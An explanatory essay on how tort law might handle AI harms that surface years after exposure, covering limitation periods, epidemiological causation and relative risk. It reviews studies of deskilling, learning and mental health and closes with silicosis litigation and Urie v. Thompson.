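# How legal systems might recognize AI harms that surface years after exposure

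## Why slow harms are hard to prove and to claim for

Tort law lets an injured person make whoever caused the injury pay for it. Its standard case is the accident, where the injury immediately follows its cause. Other harms appear much later. Miners have fallen ill decades after breathing dust, and people who worked with asbestos have developed cancer long after leaving the job. The time between exposure to a cause and the appearance of the harm is called latency. Exposure is contact with the suspected cause, which for artificial intelligence (AI) means using a system or being subject to its decisions. Some researchers and lawyers now suspect that AI systems can also cause slow harm to a person's thinking, health or finances. Anyone who suffers such harm will have to claim under rules that courts and legislatures built mostly for accidents and then altered, case by case, for dust, drugs and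 radiation.

A car under the control of a driving system hits a pedestrian on a crossing. She knows to the minute when she was injured, and a hospital has an X-ray of her broken hip. The car has a manufacturer, an owner and an insurer. Nobody doubts that the car hit her, but her lawyers may still struggle to say what went wrong inside it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that courts can deal with such accidents under long-standing doctrine, but concedes that even a detailed investigation may not establish the cause. Its example is the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018, where the fault could have lain with human oversight, the programming of the sensors or the AI system more broadly.

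A radiologist who has read scans with the help of AI for ten years finds, when the system is down for a week, that she misses tumours she would once have caught. Her loss may be real, but she may have no legal claim. Nothing happened to her on any particular day, and no doctor has a diagnosis for her. Over the decade, her hospital bought systems from three vendors, one of which has since closed. She also grew ten years older and saw fewer of the easy cases that had kept her in practice.

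### Five things a claimant needs

To recover money, the radiologist would have to prove that she suffered a kind of damage courts recognize and what caused it, file her claim in time, and identify a defendant who is able to pay. Usually she would also have to show that somebody was careless or sold a defective product. Nasseri's *When AI Hurts* lists the elements of negligence as a duty of care, a breach of the required standard, causation and damages. Carelessness and defects are difficult for the pedestrian to prove too, and latency mostly adds to the difficulty of meeting the other requirements.

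The first difficulty is damage, because a slow harm is too small at first to support a claim. No court is likely to award anything for a one per cent drop in a radiologist's accuracy. By the time her loss is large enough to sue over, she has been exposed for years, and the delay has made everything else she needs for a claim harder to get.

Time limits also make slow harms hard to claim for. A claimant must file within a limitation period, which is counted from a starting point set by law. If the period is three years and runs from the exposure, nobody can claim for a disease that takes twenty years to appear. Many legal systems therefore have a discovery rule, under which the period starts when the claimant knew, or should have known, of the injury and its likely cause. American courts developed this rule partly in cases about silicosis. Many systems also have a long-stop, or statute of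 repose, an outer deadline usually counted from the sale of a product or from the harmful act. It can end a claim before anyone knows of the harm. Gradual harm from AI fits badly with all of these rules because each needs a date. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), a proposal for assigning responsibility for AI harms, lists when the harm was induced among the gaps that need clarifying. That question has no good answer in the radiologist's case. A judge applying a discovery rule would have to decide when the radiologist should have noticed the harm, but a person whose judgment is slowly getting worse is badly placed to notice it.

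The cause of a slow harm is hard to prove for two reasons. First, evidence disappears as companies retire models and delete logs and people forget what they used and how often, and companies hold much of what remains. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* describes cases in which the harm was plainly foreseeable but the claim still fails because the company holds the information that would prove it. The usual remedy, it notes, is a rebuttable presumption of defect (the court treats the defect as proved unless the company disproves it). Second, when many weak causes each add a little to a harm, a claimant may be unable to show that any one of them made the difference, even with perfect records.

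Harms with many weak causes also tend to have many defendants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as uncertain whether existing liability rules can cope with general-purpose AI, in part because responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Over ten years of use, each change of vendor or model adds to that list. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) compares this with nuclear energy, where losses from long-term exposure to radiation were at first imperceptible and complicated both claims and the allocation of liability. Nuclear liability regimes address part of this problem through channeling, which makes one party liable for the damage regardless of who contributed to it. The same work suggests that choosing such a party for AI may be nearly infeasible because the contributions are so hard to trace.

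Even if the radiologist finds the right company, it may have dissolved or sold its assets by then, and its insurance may have covered only claims made during the policy year. A solvent company can still run out of money if thousands of people discover the same harm within a short time. The pedestrian has few of these worries because she can sue while the car's maker and its insurer still exist.

### Which slow AI harms count as damage

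Slow harm from AI could affect a person's cognition and skill, mental or physical health, or finances. Courts treat these as different kinds of damage and are much more generous with some than with others.

Damage to health is the easiest kind of harm to recover compensation for. Nearly all legal systems recognize bodily injury, and most recognize mental illness that a psychiatrist can diagnose. In most systems, a user who develops severe depression has suffered a recognized kind of damage, even if she cannot prove its cause. Claims are weaker without a diagnosis. English courts, for example, generally refuse damages in negligence for distress or anxiety that does not amount to a recognized psychiatric illness. Ten years of worse sleep and fewer friends would probably not qualify. People whose exposure has raised their risk of a disease they do not yet have face the same problem, and only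 some US states let them recover the cost of medical monitoring.

Financial harm meets a different obstacle. Pure economic loss is lost money that does not result from injury to the claimant's body or property. Courts are wary of negligence claims for it because one mistake can cost an almost unlimited number of people money. Nasseri notes this caution in Canadian law and describes a case that tests it. Ontario school boards are suing Meta, TikTok and Snap for designing platforms that, the boards allege, disrupted education and diverted their resources. The boards must show that their relationship with the companies is close enough to create a duty of care. Claimants who have lost money because of an algorithm can sometimes avoid the obstacle by suing in contract or under discrimination or consumer credit statutes, or by asking a public authority to return what it wrongly took.

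Those routes work best when a claimant can point to a decision. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay comparing AI with PFAS, a family of persistent industrial chemicals, gives an example of a financial harm with no such decision. A hiring system that ranks an applicant a little lower each time can do as much damage over the years as one that rejects her, but a rejection is visible and she may never learn of the lower rankings. The essay predicts that some AI harms will build up at low doses in this way, and that the people harmed will be almost impossible to identify individually.

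Loss of cognition or skill is the hardest harm to claim for. If the loss is a symptom of disease or brain injury, it counts as bodily injury and the ordinary rules apply. But the radiologist has lost an ability without having a disease, and the consequence a court could most easily value is her lower earnings, which look a lot like pure economic loss. Her claim may therefore fail as a health claim because she has no diagnosis, and as a financial claim because she has no injury. She might do better against her employer, with whom she has a contract, than against the company that made the software, but she would still have to prove what caused the decline.

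### Cause in a population and cause in a person

Courts usually decide causation with the but-for test. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) states that, in lawsuits over drugs and toxic substances, an exposure caused an outcome if and only if the outcome would not have occurred without the exposure. Courts make exceptions, some of the most important in asbestos cases. In a civil case, the claimant must prove causation on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that its probability is above 50%.

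The but-for test requires a comparison with something nobody can observe, which is what would have happened to this person without the exposure. The comparison is easy for the pedestrian, because a hip does not break on a crossing without some outside cause. For slow harms, it is the main point in dispute. In *The Probability of Causation*, Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) imagine a man called Ted who smoked for twenty years, lived beside a busy road and developed lung cancer. They argue that it is a mistake to ask for "the" cause of Ted's cancer, because smoking and air pollution do not exclude each other. Each may have been a but-for cause, and the probabilities that each was a cause can add up to more than one. This helps the radiologist a little, because she need not show that AI alone eroded her skill. She must still show that she would have kept more of it without AI.

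The evidence nearly always comes from groups, because nobody can observe what would have happened to one person without the exposure. Lawyers therefore ask two questions about cause. General causation is whether an exposure can cause this kind of harm in people at all, and specific causation is whether it caused this claimant's harm. *Causation, Truth, and the Law* (2008) illustrates the difference with the solvent TCE. A claim about TCE and cancer in a population concerns how probable or severe the disease is in that population, whereas the claim that TCE caused John Smith's cancer depends on what would have happened to him without the exposure.

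General causation is a question for epidemiology, the study of how disease is distributed in populations and why. In the 1950s Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of nonsmokers. This is an association, meaning that two things occur together more often than chance would produce. An association can arise without causation, for instance when exposed people differ from unexposed people in some other way that affects their risk of disease. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of the science manual written for US judges, calls such differences the "Achilles' heel" of studies that only observe people. *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (National Academies, 2025), from the manual's current edition, explains that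 there is often no alternative to such studies for toxic substances, because researchers cannot ethically expose people to a suspected poison.

To decide when an association is probably causal, epidemiologists still use nine considerations that Bradford Hill set out in a lecture in 1965. *Acute hepatitis of unknown aetiology in children*, a study that applies them to an outbreak of liver disease, defines them roughly as follows:

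- Strength: a strong association is more likely to be causal than a weak one.
- Consistency: different observers using different methods find the same thing.
- Specificity: one main factor best predicts the outcome.
- Temporality: the cause comes before the effect.
- Biological gradient: the effect changes with the dose.
- Plausibility: there is a reasoned theoretical basis for the link.
- Coherence: the link does not conflict with what is otherwise known.
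- Experiment: experimental research supports it.
- Analogy: something similar happens in another area.

Bradford Hill did not mean these as "hard and fast rules of evidence" (quoted in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*), and *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* finds it ironic that his lecture became famous as a checklist. His considerations still show where a case about AI would be strong or weak. Researchers can measure dose, at least in hours of use. They can also run experiments, since giving people a chatbot for a month does not raise the ethical problems of exposing them to asbestos. A ten-year randomized trial would be much harder to run, so evidence on very slow effects will probably be observational. Temporality is a serious problem in observational studies. If people who are already losing confidence in their own judgment use AI more, heavy users will show worse skills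 even if AI did nothing to them. Specificity will usually be poor as well, because depression and fading skills have many causes and neither has features that identify AI as the source.

### From relative risk to a probability

Even if researchers establish general causation, the claimant must still show that the exposure caused her own harm. Green and colleagues say that inferring this from evidence about a group is "beyond the limits of epidemiology", but that courts do it anyway because they have to decide cases.

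The tool they use is the relative risk (RR), the rate of a harm among exposed people divided by the rate among comparable unexposed people. Say that 100 in every 10,000 unexposed people develop some illness, and 150 in every 10,000 exposed people do. The relative risk is 150/100, or 1.5. If the two groups are otherwise alike, about 100 of the exposed people would have fallen ill anyway, and the exposure accounts for the other 50. Pick one of the 150 at random, and the chance that the exposure was responsible is 50/150, one third. In general, with a rate I₁ among the exposed and I₀ among the unexposed,

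probability of causation = (I₁ − I₀) / I₁ = (RR − 1) / RR.

The result exceeds one half exactly when the relative risk exceeds 2. *Causality and Association* (2007) calls the underlying standard of proof the "51% rule", under which a court treats an outcome as causal if the chance that it was causal is above 50%. The table applies the rule to four exposures with the same background rate of 100 cases per 10,000 people.

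| Cases per 10,000 exposed people | Relative risk | Cases due to the exposure | Probability of causation | Result if every case goes to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.5 | 50 | 33% | All 150 lose |
| 200 | 2 | 100 | 50% | All 200 lose |
| 300 | 3 | 200 | 67% | All 300 win |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1,900 | 95% | All 2,000 win |

In the top row, the defendant made 50 people ill and pays none of them. When there are 300 cases, it made 200 people ill but pays all 300, including 100 who would have been ill anyway. Green and colleagues report that commentators have criticized this all-or-nothing result, and that the American judge Richard Posner and others wanted damages in proportion to the probability of causation. Under that rule, each claimant in the top row would receive a third of her loss. As of 2011, no court had adopted such a rule for toxic substances.

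The bottom row is the relative risk that Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, uses for smoking and lung cancer. The arithmetic hardly matters there, but it matters a great deal for weak causes of common conditions. An AI system that raised the rate of depression among its users by half would injure a great many people if it were widely used, yet under a strict reading of the rule none of them would be compensated. *Causality and Association* records an argument for an even stricter test, in which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, and not just the estimate, should exceed 2, which small early studies would seldom achieve.

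Courts disagree on how strictly to read the rule. Some require a relative risk above 2, while others let a claimant add evidence about herself. In 2002, a federal court in New Jersey declined to treat a relative risk of 2 as a "password" and weighed the figure with the other evidence. Green and colleagues show how individual evidence can help. Suppose that genes account for half of the background cases of the illness. Among the 150 exposed people who are ill, genes then explain 50 cases, other background causes explain 50, and the exposure explains 50. A claimant whose test rules out the genetic cause belongs to the remaining 100, so the probability that the exposure caused her illness rises from a third to a half. Any relative risk above 1.5 would now be enough. But the method works only if people know the competing causes and can test for them, so it offers little help to someone with depression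 or a fading skill.

A relative risk is also an average that may describe hardly anyone. Green and colleagues quote an example from Ofer Shpilberg and others in which an overall relative risk of 1.5 conceals a fivefold risk in a tenth of the population and a 1.1-fold risk in the rest. By the formula, the probability of causation is 80% for an ill member of the vulnerable tenth and 9% for an ill person from the other group. If AI systems do most of their harm to a vulnerable minority, as seems plausible for mental health, the strongest claims will look weak until somebody works out what makes those claimants vulnerable. A claimant must also have had a similar amount of exposure to the people in the study. The manual warns that a study of people who smoked half a pack a day for 20 years cannot simply be applied to someone who smoked two packs a day for 30. AI products also change every few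 months, so two people with the same hours of use may have had different exposures.

A deeper problem with the formula is that it gives only a minimum. Dawid and colleagues show that group data alone can only place the probability of causation between two bounds, and that (RR − 1)/RR is the lower one. For the 150 cases, their method gives a range from one third to certainty. Causation would be certain if the exposure protected the 100 people who were going to fall ill and made 150 other people ill instead, which would produce the same totals. One can often dismiss this possibility for a poison, but it is harder to dismiss for a chatbot that might comfort some lonely users and make others worse. Broadbent concludes that a relative risk above 2 can prove causation on the balance of probabilities if the claimant is typical of the group, but that a relative risk below 2 does not disprove it.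 The statistics therefore do not support defendants who treat 2 as a threshold in both directions.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised the objection that bears most directly on slow harms, which is that the formula counts extra cases but misses those that would have happened anyway and that the exposure brought forward. Höfler (2005) points out in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* that courts treat this as causation too, since a cause is something without which the harm would not have happened, or would have happened later. An endnote in *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates the problem with two imaginary pairs of twins, with one twin in each pair exposed. In the first pair, both twins die during the study, but the exposed twin dies earlier. In the second pair, both survive. By the end, one of the two exposed people and one of the two unexposed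 people have died, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of causation of zero, even though the exposure certainly shortened the first man's life. The error favours defendants, and Green and colleagues say that for most chronic diseases of adulthood epidemiologists cannot tell new cases from accelerated ones.

Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), a post on a lawyer's blog, disputes this, arguing that epidemiologists have several ways to calculate relative risk within particular windows of time after first exposure. The objection has some merit, because a window can reveal that harm is arriving early. If the researchers in the twin example had stopped counting between the first death and the second, they would have seen one death among the exposed and none among the unexposed. But they could not have told from the window how many of the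 cases inside it would have happened later anyway. For that, according to Höfler, researchers need a biological model of how the disease progresses, which they rarely have.

The dispute matters to the radiologist's claim. Unaided skill may fade with age anyway, so a decade of AI use could well have brought her decline forward without increasing the number of radiologists who eventually lose the skill. A study that compared users and non-users at retirement might then find no difference. If she persuaded a court that she lost her skill eight years early, she would recover damages only for those eight years. Green and colleagues note that a defendant who only hastens a harm, such as chronic back pain that would have developed anyway, owes less than one who causes a lifetime of it.

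## What studies show about slow effects of AI use

The best evidence on a case like the radiologist's comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspected growths on the screen while they work. Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. A loss of skill ought to lower this rate, which many hospitals already collect.

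### Skill at work

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, yet their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

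A defendant's expert would have several grounds for challenging this study. It had no group of endoscopists who went without AI throughout. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors seeing different patients might find fewer adenomas whether or not they use AI. Even with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either lost skill or a change in the patients could explain that.

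Two longer studies found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Okumura and colleagues studied a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025). The centre had 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

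| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 13 | 53 |
| Colonoscopies | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, about a third with AI | 4,712, half with AI |
| Length | 6 months | 3.5 years | 3 years |
| When doctors worked without AI | On some days, while using it on others | After giving it up | In some rooms, while colleagues or they themselves used it in others |
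| What the study counted | Patients with an adenoma | Patients with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Patients with an adenoma |
| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 29.7% before, 30.0% after | Did not decline |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result may be temporary, appearing while doctors are using AI on other patients and fading once they stop. If so, a claimant's loss would be small, because she could recover most of it by working unaided for a while. The Japanese result does not fit this explanation well, since AI was in use there throughout. But doctors could have improved with practice over the three years, which could hide some loss.

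The Norwegian study does not rule out a loss either. For its six experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which overlaps the Polish one. These doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention and so never come to depend on it.

The study closest to the radiologist's experience is much weaker as proof. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year with 42 staff of a North American hospital system that had begun planning radiation treatment with AI. They held 24 interviews and five workshops and observed 52 work sessions. Planning became 15% faster. One senior doctor told them, "My intuition is rusting," and by the ninth month at least three of the seven dosimetrists, who design the treatment plans, said they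 had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, it took them longer than it once had. This exercise was informal, and the study had no comparison hospital. It is still good evidence that clinicians notice a change. That could even hurt them in court, because a doctor who says in the first year that her intuition is rusting has arguably discovered her injury.

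*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) describes a survey in which Subramanya and others questioned knowledge workers twice. Heavier users of generative AI reported more dependence on it, and more dependent workers reported more loss of skill. The researchers did not test the workers' skills, so the survey can't show whether those skills had actually declined.

Other workers kept some of their gains from AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews a three-month randomized experiment with 133 patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not, while juniors showed no average gain. In a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, those with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour and kept part of that improvement when the system went down.

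Patients have benefited too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. Software can help the radiologist's patients while she loses skill, so the trial doesn't refute her claim, but it makes it harder for her to argue that the hospital was careless to buy the software.

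### Learning and memory

Experiments with students provide firmer evidence of cause, because researchers can decide who gets AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomized experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. The students were in about fifty Turkish classrooms and had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Those with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group on practice problems, but 17% worse on an exam taken without the chatbot. A second version, which gave hints instead of solutions, largely avoided the drop in exam scores. That result would be useful to a claimant, who in many product cases has to show that a safer design was available.

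Shorter experiments had similar results. Riva and colleagues describe one with 1,222 participants, in which people who lost an AI assistant after about ten minutes solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had it. In another, 52 software developers learned a new programming library, and those with AI scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. But the review also covers experiments in which AI helped people learn. Undergraduates who used ordinary generative AI to study an unfamiliar topic scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests taken without it, and the gain was still there a week later. In a trial with 194 physics students, students learned more in less time from an AI tutor built to make them work than from a class.

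In the longest study of learning, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) inferred AI use from students' behaviour in ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which were hard to paste at the time. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 26.9% among college students and 31.3% among high-school students, with no detectable change among fifth-graders. In 6,698 answers from supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems (confidence interval 2% to 44%). In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

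Rismanchian and colleagues' claim that only AI use predicts this reversal seems too strong. The rise in unsupervised test scores is good evidence that students used AI to answer the questions, but the fall in supervised test scores could have a separate cause, such as weaker reading, which would hurt students more on word problems than on graphs. The study cannot link one student's AI use to that student's later failure. Four of its five authors work for the company that owns the platform.

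The best-known study of memory is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and others. They divided 54 adults into groups that wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, in three 20-minute sessions over four months, and recorded electrical activity in their brains. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the first session, 83% of this group could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Eighteen volunteers returned for a final session and switched conditions. Former ChatGPT users remained less engaged when they wrote without it, the result that attracted the most attention, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026).

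That result rests on only some of the 18, since the others were moving in the opposite direction. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the sample size, the analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistent reporting and limited transparency. Lower connectivity during a task is not an injury, and someone who lets a chatbot write an essay has less reason to remember it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) treats irreversible decline caused by AI as an open hypothesis.

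### Mental health

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports the main trial of chatbots and loneliness, which lasted four weeks. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text or by voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. At the end, people who had used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers randomized only the type of chatbot and the topic, and largely let participants choose how long to use it. The result about heavy use is therefore an association, and lonely people may well talk to chatbots more. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show whether using one is worse than using none.

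A chatbot designed for treatment had better results. Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, gave one to about half of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After four weeks, the chatbot users' symptoms had improved more than those of people on a waiting list. This is weak evidence that general-purpose chatbots are safe, but it suggests that a chatbot's design affects mental health outcomes, as it does outcomes in mathematics teaching.

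Evidence on delusions is at an earlier stage. Pierre and colleagues (2025) published the case of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had also slept too little and was taking prescribed stimulants, and either can contribute to psychosis. Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and found a few dozen whose use appeared to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. Staff record chatbot use only when they hear of it and think it matters, so the true number could be much higher. The study also did not compare these patients with similar patients who did not use chatbots. Such cases could help a psychiatrist explain how a chatbot that agrees with everything might strengthen a delusion, but they cannot show how often this happens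 or how many of the patients would have become ill anyway.

### How the evidence fares under Bradford Hill's considerations

The effects are mostly modest. The fall in the Polish detection rate would be serious for patients if it were real, but a change in which patients came for colonoscopies could produce a fall of that size.

The findings are more consistent for some kinds of harm than for others. The three colonoscopy studies disagree. The learning experiments agree more than they first appear to, because students tend to learn less when AI gives them answers and more when it explains or makes them work. A court might therefore accept that a chatbot that gives students answers can impair learning, but reject the broader claim that AI use does.

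In the experiments, students took the exam after using AI, so the order of events is clear. It is much less clear for mental health. Somebody in the early stages of psychosis may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and spend the night talking to a chatbot, so heavy use could be a symptom of the illness before it is a cause. Doctors' notes will seldom show whether the illness or the heavy use came first.

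There is little evidence on dose and response, meaning whether more AI use leads to more harm. The ALEKS effects grew over time and were larger among older students, who have freer access to AI, but these patterns reflect opportunity to use AI, not measured use. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, heavier users did worse, but that comparison has the problem already described. Convincing evidence would come from a trial that assigned people to different amounts of use and found more harm at each higher level.

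Skill loss from AI use is plausible, because people need practice to acquire skills and usually to keep them. Evidence from older tools is mixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation showed a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years. It also cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills.

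The evidence as a whole would probably support a finding that some uses of AI can make people learn less over days or weeks. The radiologist needs a finding that AI causes lasting loss of an established skill, which the evidence does not yet support. Sánchez similarly concludes that the medical studies do not establish how large or lasting such effects are. For delusions, the case reports justify proper studies but would not satisfy a court that required epidemiological proof.

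### Whether any study gives a usable relative risk

None of these studies gives a relative risk for lasting harm to a user. Most report averages, such as average exam scores, but calculating a relative risk requires counting the people who were harmed, so researchers must first define harm. For radiologists, it might mean falling below the certification standard. Until researchers set such a threshold, they cannot convert a 17% drop in the average score into a probability that AI harmed a particular student.

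The ALEKS result implies that the odds of a wrong answer rose by a factor of 1.33, or 1.8 at the upper end of the confidence interval. The relative risk of a wrong answer would be lower than that, and therefore below 2. But the students included an unknown number who never used AI, so if AI was the cause, its effect on those who did use it must have been larger.

Patients of the Polish endoscopists might want a relative risk for missed adenomas. That risk, and possibly the outcome of a claim, depends on how many patients actually had an adenoma, which the detection rate does not show and nobody measured. If 50% did in both periods, the doctors missed adenomas in 21.6% of patients before AI and 27.6% after it, a relative risk of 1.3. If only 34% did, the figures are 5.6% and 11.6%, and the relative risk is 2.1.

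One study gives a relative risk for a benefit of AI. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, reported a conference study in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it, a relative risk of 0.53. The study compared two periods, and other things may also have improved between them.

### The disappearing comparison group

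To calculate a relative risk from AI exposure, researchers need a group of unexposed people, and that group is shrinking. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that the share of doctors using AI every day rose from 10% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. Doctors who still avoid it may be older, work in poorer hospitals or distrust technology, and any of these could affect their skills. Many people who think they do not use AI encounter it in search engines and office software.

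Counting users as non-users makes a harmful exposure look safer than it is. Suppose 300 per 10,000 users of a system develop an illness, compared with 100 per 10,000 people who never use it. The true relative risk is 3, and by the usual formula users who fall ill would win their cases. If half of the supposed non-users are really users, the rate in that group rises to 200 per 10,000, the measured relative risk drops to 1.5, and the same claimants would lose. Budzyń and colleagues raise a related worry about earlier trials of AI in colonoscopy, in which doctors working without AI on a given day may have been using it on other days. If this earlier use had already weakened their skills, the trials overstated the benefit of AI.

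The AI products people use also keep changing. The students in Turkey used GPT-4 in 2023, and the three colonoscopy studies did not all use the same software. By the time a ten-year study ended, companies would have replaced the product many times, and a defendant could argue that the results were about a product it no longer sold. Researchers could reduce this problem by studying features that persist across versions, such as whether a system gives answers before the user has tried.

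Heavy users of AI differ from light users in ways that statistical adjustment cannot fully remove. Random assignment solves this problem, but trials usually last days or weeks, so their results are a poor guide to effects ten years later. A small early loss of skill might level off, grow as people practise less, or vanish once they adapt, and a month-long trial cannot show which will happen.

### Studies that would settle it

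The most useful trial of AI's effect on professional skill would introduce AI to hospitals in random order over several years. All the doctors would take the same test without AI before the first hospital started and every six months afterwards. Radiologists could read old scans whose correct diagnosis is known, so the test would not deny any patient useful software. Hospitals still waiting for AI would be the comparison group, and a month without AI at the end would show whether any loss of skill was temporary. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in turn.

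Trainees need a separate study because they may never acquire the skill. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomized trials with 3,158 patients. It finds that trainees detect more adenomas when they use AI, and identifies their later performance without it as the priority for research. A trial could give half of a year's trainees AI from the start and the other half only after they qualify. Such a trial becomes harder to run each year because fewer trainees arrive without years of AI use.

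Even once nearly everyone uses AI, researchers can still run a randomized trial of using it less. They could pay a randomly chosen half of a group of heavy users to cut their hours for a year, then compare the two halves. This would test the effect of the amount of use without needing people who had never been exposed, but it would miss damage that was already permanent.

Studies of rare illnesses need far more participants. Suppose a psychiatric illness appears in one person in 1,000 each year, and heavy chatbot use doubles the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group for a year. The MIT and OpenAI trial had 981 people across all its groups, for four weeks. A more practical design would link chatbot logs to health records, with users' consent, and check whether heavy use began before the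 first symptoms. It could also compare each person's months of heavy and light use, which controls for fixed differences between people, such as genes and upbringing. Researchers could do this only if the companies had kept the logs and agreed to share them.

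## Silicosis: when the time limit starts

The first workers' compensation laws covered accidents. Britain's Act of 1897 applied to "personal injury by accident", and most of the laws that American states passed from 1911 onwards used similar words. A man who lost a hand in a press could collect a modest sum without proving that his employer had been careless, but one who breathed silica dust for twenty years usually got nothing, since there had been no accident. Silica is the main ingredient of sand and of many rocks. Fine particles of it scar the lungs and cause silicosis, which often takes decades to appear.

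Workers these laws didn't cover could sometimes sue their employers, and in the 1930s many Americans with silicosis did. The best-known suits came from the Hawks Nest Tunnel in West Virginia, where men drilled through almost pure silica in 1930 and 1931 and several hundred died. The dust was so thick that many fell ill within a year or two, so the cause was fairly obvious. Employers and insurers, alarmed by such lawsuits, supported new laws that compensated workers for silicosis, though often with low caps and short deadlines. A worker with the usual, slower form of the disease who had to sue still needed to show that the time limit had not passed.

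### Thirty years of dust and a three-year limit

Tom Urie, whose case the US Supreme Court decided in *Urie v. Thompson* (1949), worked as a fireman on the Missouri Pacific Railroad's steam locomotives from about 1910. Locomotives drop sand on the rails for grip. Urie claimed that the railroad's sand was 80 to 90 per cent silica and that badly adjusted equipment released too much of it, so dust blew into the cab. In May 1940 he became too ill to work, and doctors diagnosed silicosis within weeks. He sued on 25 November 1941 under the Federal Employers' Liability Act, which lets railroad workers sue their employers for negligence.

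The Act gave him three years to sue from the date his cause of action "accrued", meaning the date his right to sue began. His claim was too late if it had accrued before 25 November 1938. The railroad argued that it had, because a man who had breathed silica since 1910 must have contracted silicosis long before 1938, whether he knew it or not. The Court also considered the argument that every breath of dust was a separate wrong with its own three-year limit. Under that argument, Urie could have claimed only for the dust he breathed in his last eighteen months at work.

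The Court rejected both arguments. The first would have started the clock at a moment "unknown and inherently unknowable even in retrospect", and Urie would have lost his rights for failing to diagnose a disease before he had symptoms. The second would have left him with a small part of his damages, or with nothing if he had moved to a dust-free job more than three years before he learned of the disease. The Court did not believe that Congress meant to attach such consequences to "blameless ignorance". It added that time limits traditionally require people to sue within a set period after they have notice that someone has violated their rights, and Urie had no notice before 1940.

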